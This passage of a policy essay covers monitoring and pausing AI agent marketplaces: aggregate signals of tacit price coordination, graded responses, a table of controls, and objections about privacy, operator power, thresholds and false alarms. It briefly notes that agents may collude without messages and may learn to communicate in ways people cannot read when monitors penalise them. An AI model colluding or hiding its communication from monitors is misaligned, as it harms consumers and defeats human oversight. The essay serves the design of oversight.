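Operators can monitor aggregate behaviour for patterns across many agents, such as prices that rise together, bids that reinforce one another or sudden mass switching. This can reveal coordination even when the agents exchange no messages, but it does not show why a pattern occurs. Petrol stations may raise prices together because their software has stopped competing or because oil has become more expensive, so the operator also needs cost data.

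In a federation, the marketplace operator is in the best position to do this monitoring. Reid and colleagues want the rules to require members to share data, since sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to share it voluntarily. Members don't have to reveal everything. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. But fraud is easier to look for than a new emergent behaviour, because banks already have many examples of it.

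Joint stress tests can show the operator which measurements change before harm occurs. The operator can then attach graded responses to those measurements, from limiting the rate of requests to pausing the whole platform. The evidence that such a pause would work for AI agents is still mostly an analogy with finance. An exchange controls whether a trade takes place, but agents on a paused marketplace may keep interacting by email. They may also have obligations elsewhere that fall due during the pause.

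| Control | One organisation | Agreed federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The company's own access system | A shared service that every member can check | Voluntary credentials, with no widely trusted issuer |
| Message records | One log of the whole chain | A shared log of records that each member signs | Each organisation's own log and voluntary incident reports |
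| Channel limits | Fixed formats and restricted access | Formats, quotas and delays that the platform enforces | Each organisation limits where its own agents may go |
| Aggregate monitoring | The company observes all its agents | The platform operator, using members' data | No operator; methods are at an early stage |
| Pause for everyone | The company | The platform operator | Nobody; each organisation can pause only its own agents |

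### Objections

The open internet has no equivalent of CME. The 2010 pause was simple partly because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges, and a study by Madhavan found that funds with the most extreme prices tended to be those whose trading was more fragmented. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought operators together to plan a halt across platforms, and that an operator who triggered one might lack legal protection for the disruption it caused. Partial controls are more realistic. A payment network can delay agents' purchases, and a registry can withdraw a dangerous tool, but each controls only what passes through it.

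Shared records also create a surveillance risk. A log of every agent's messages could expose a family's medical appointments or a company's negotiating position. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail. A platform for agents could also limit what it collects, by recording only totals routinely and asking for message contents after an incident. This protects privacy but weakens detection, since a subtle problem may be visible only in the messages. Monitoring may also encourage agents to communicate in ways people can't read, especially if developers penalise them in training for what the monitor finds.

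Whoever operates these controls gains considerable power. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could pause competitors' agents and call it a safety measure. Stock exchanges reduce this danger by publishing their limits and applying them automatically to everyone, but that approach is difficult to combine with secret triggers. A reasonable compromise would be for the operator to publish who can order a pause, how long it may last and how to appeal, while an independent auditor checks the confidential thresholds and how the operator uses them.

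Setting the thresholds is hard. Exchanges can consult decades of prices, but nobody yet knows what normal behaviour looks like in a market full of AI agents, and it may change with every new model. Comparing current prices with recent ones helps, but it can miss a steady rise. A price that rises by 1% a day is always about 16% above its average for the previous 30 days, so an alarm set at 20% would never sound, even though the price would be almost 38 times as high after a year. A fixed ceiling would catch this rise, but someone would have to revise it when costs changed for good reasons.

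False alarms may be the most serious practical problem. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 markets every day with a monitor that detects 90% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary markets. If one harmful episode begins every ten days, the monitor will produce about 100 false alarms in that time and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Pausing a market for five seconds after each false alarm would interrupt trading for a little over eight minutes in total, while closing it for a day each time would lose 100 market-days of trading to prevent at most one episode. A sensitive alarm is therefore practical when the first response is brief and easy to reverse, but a long closure needs stronger evidence.
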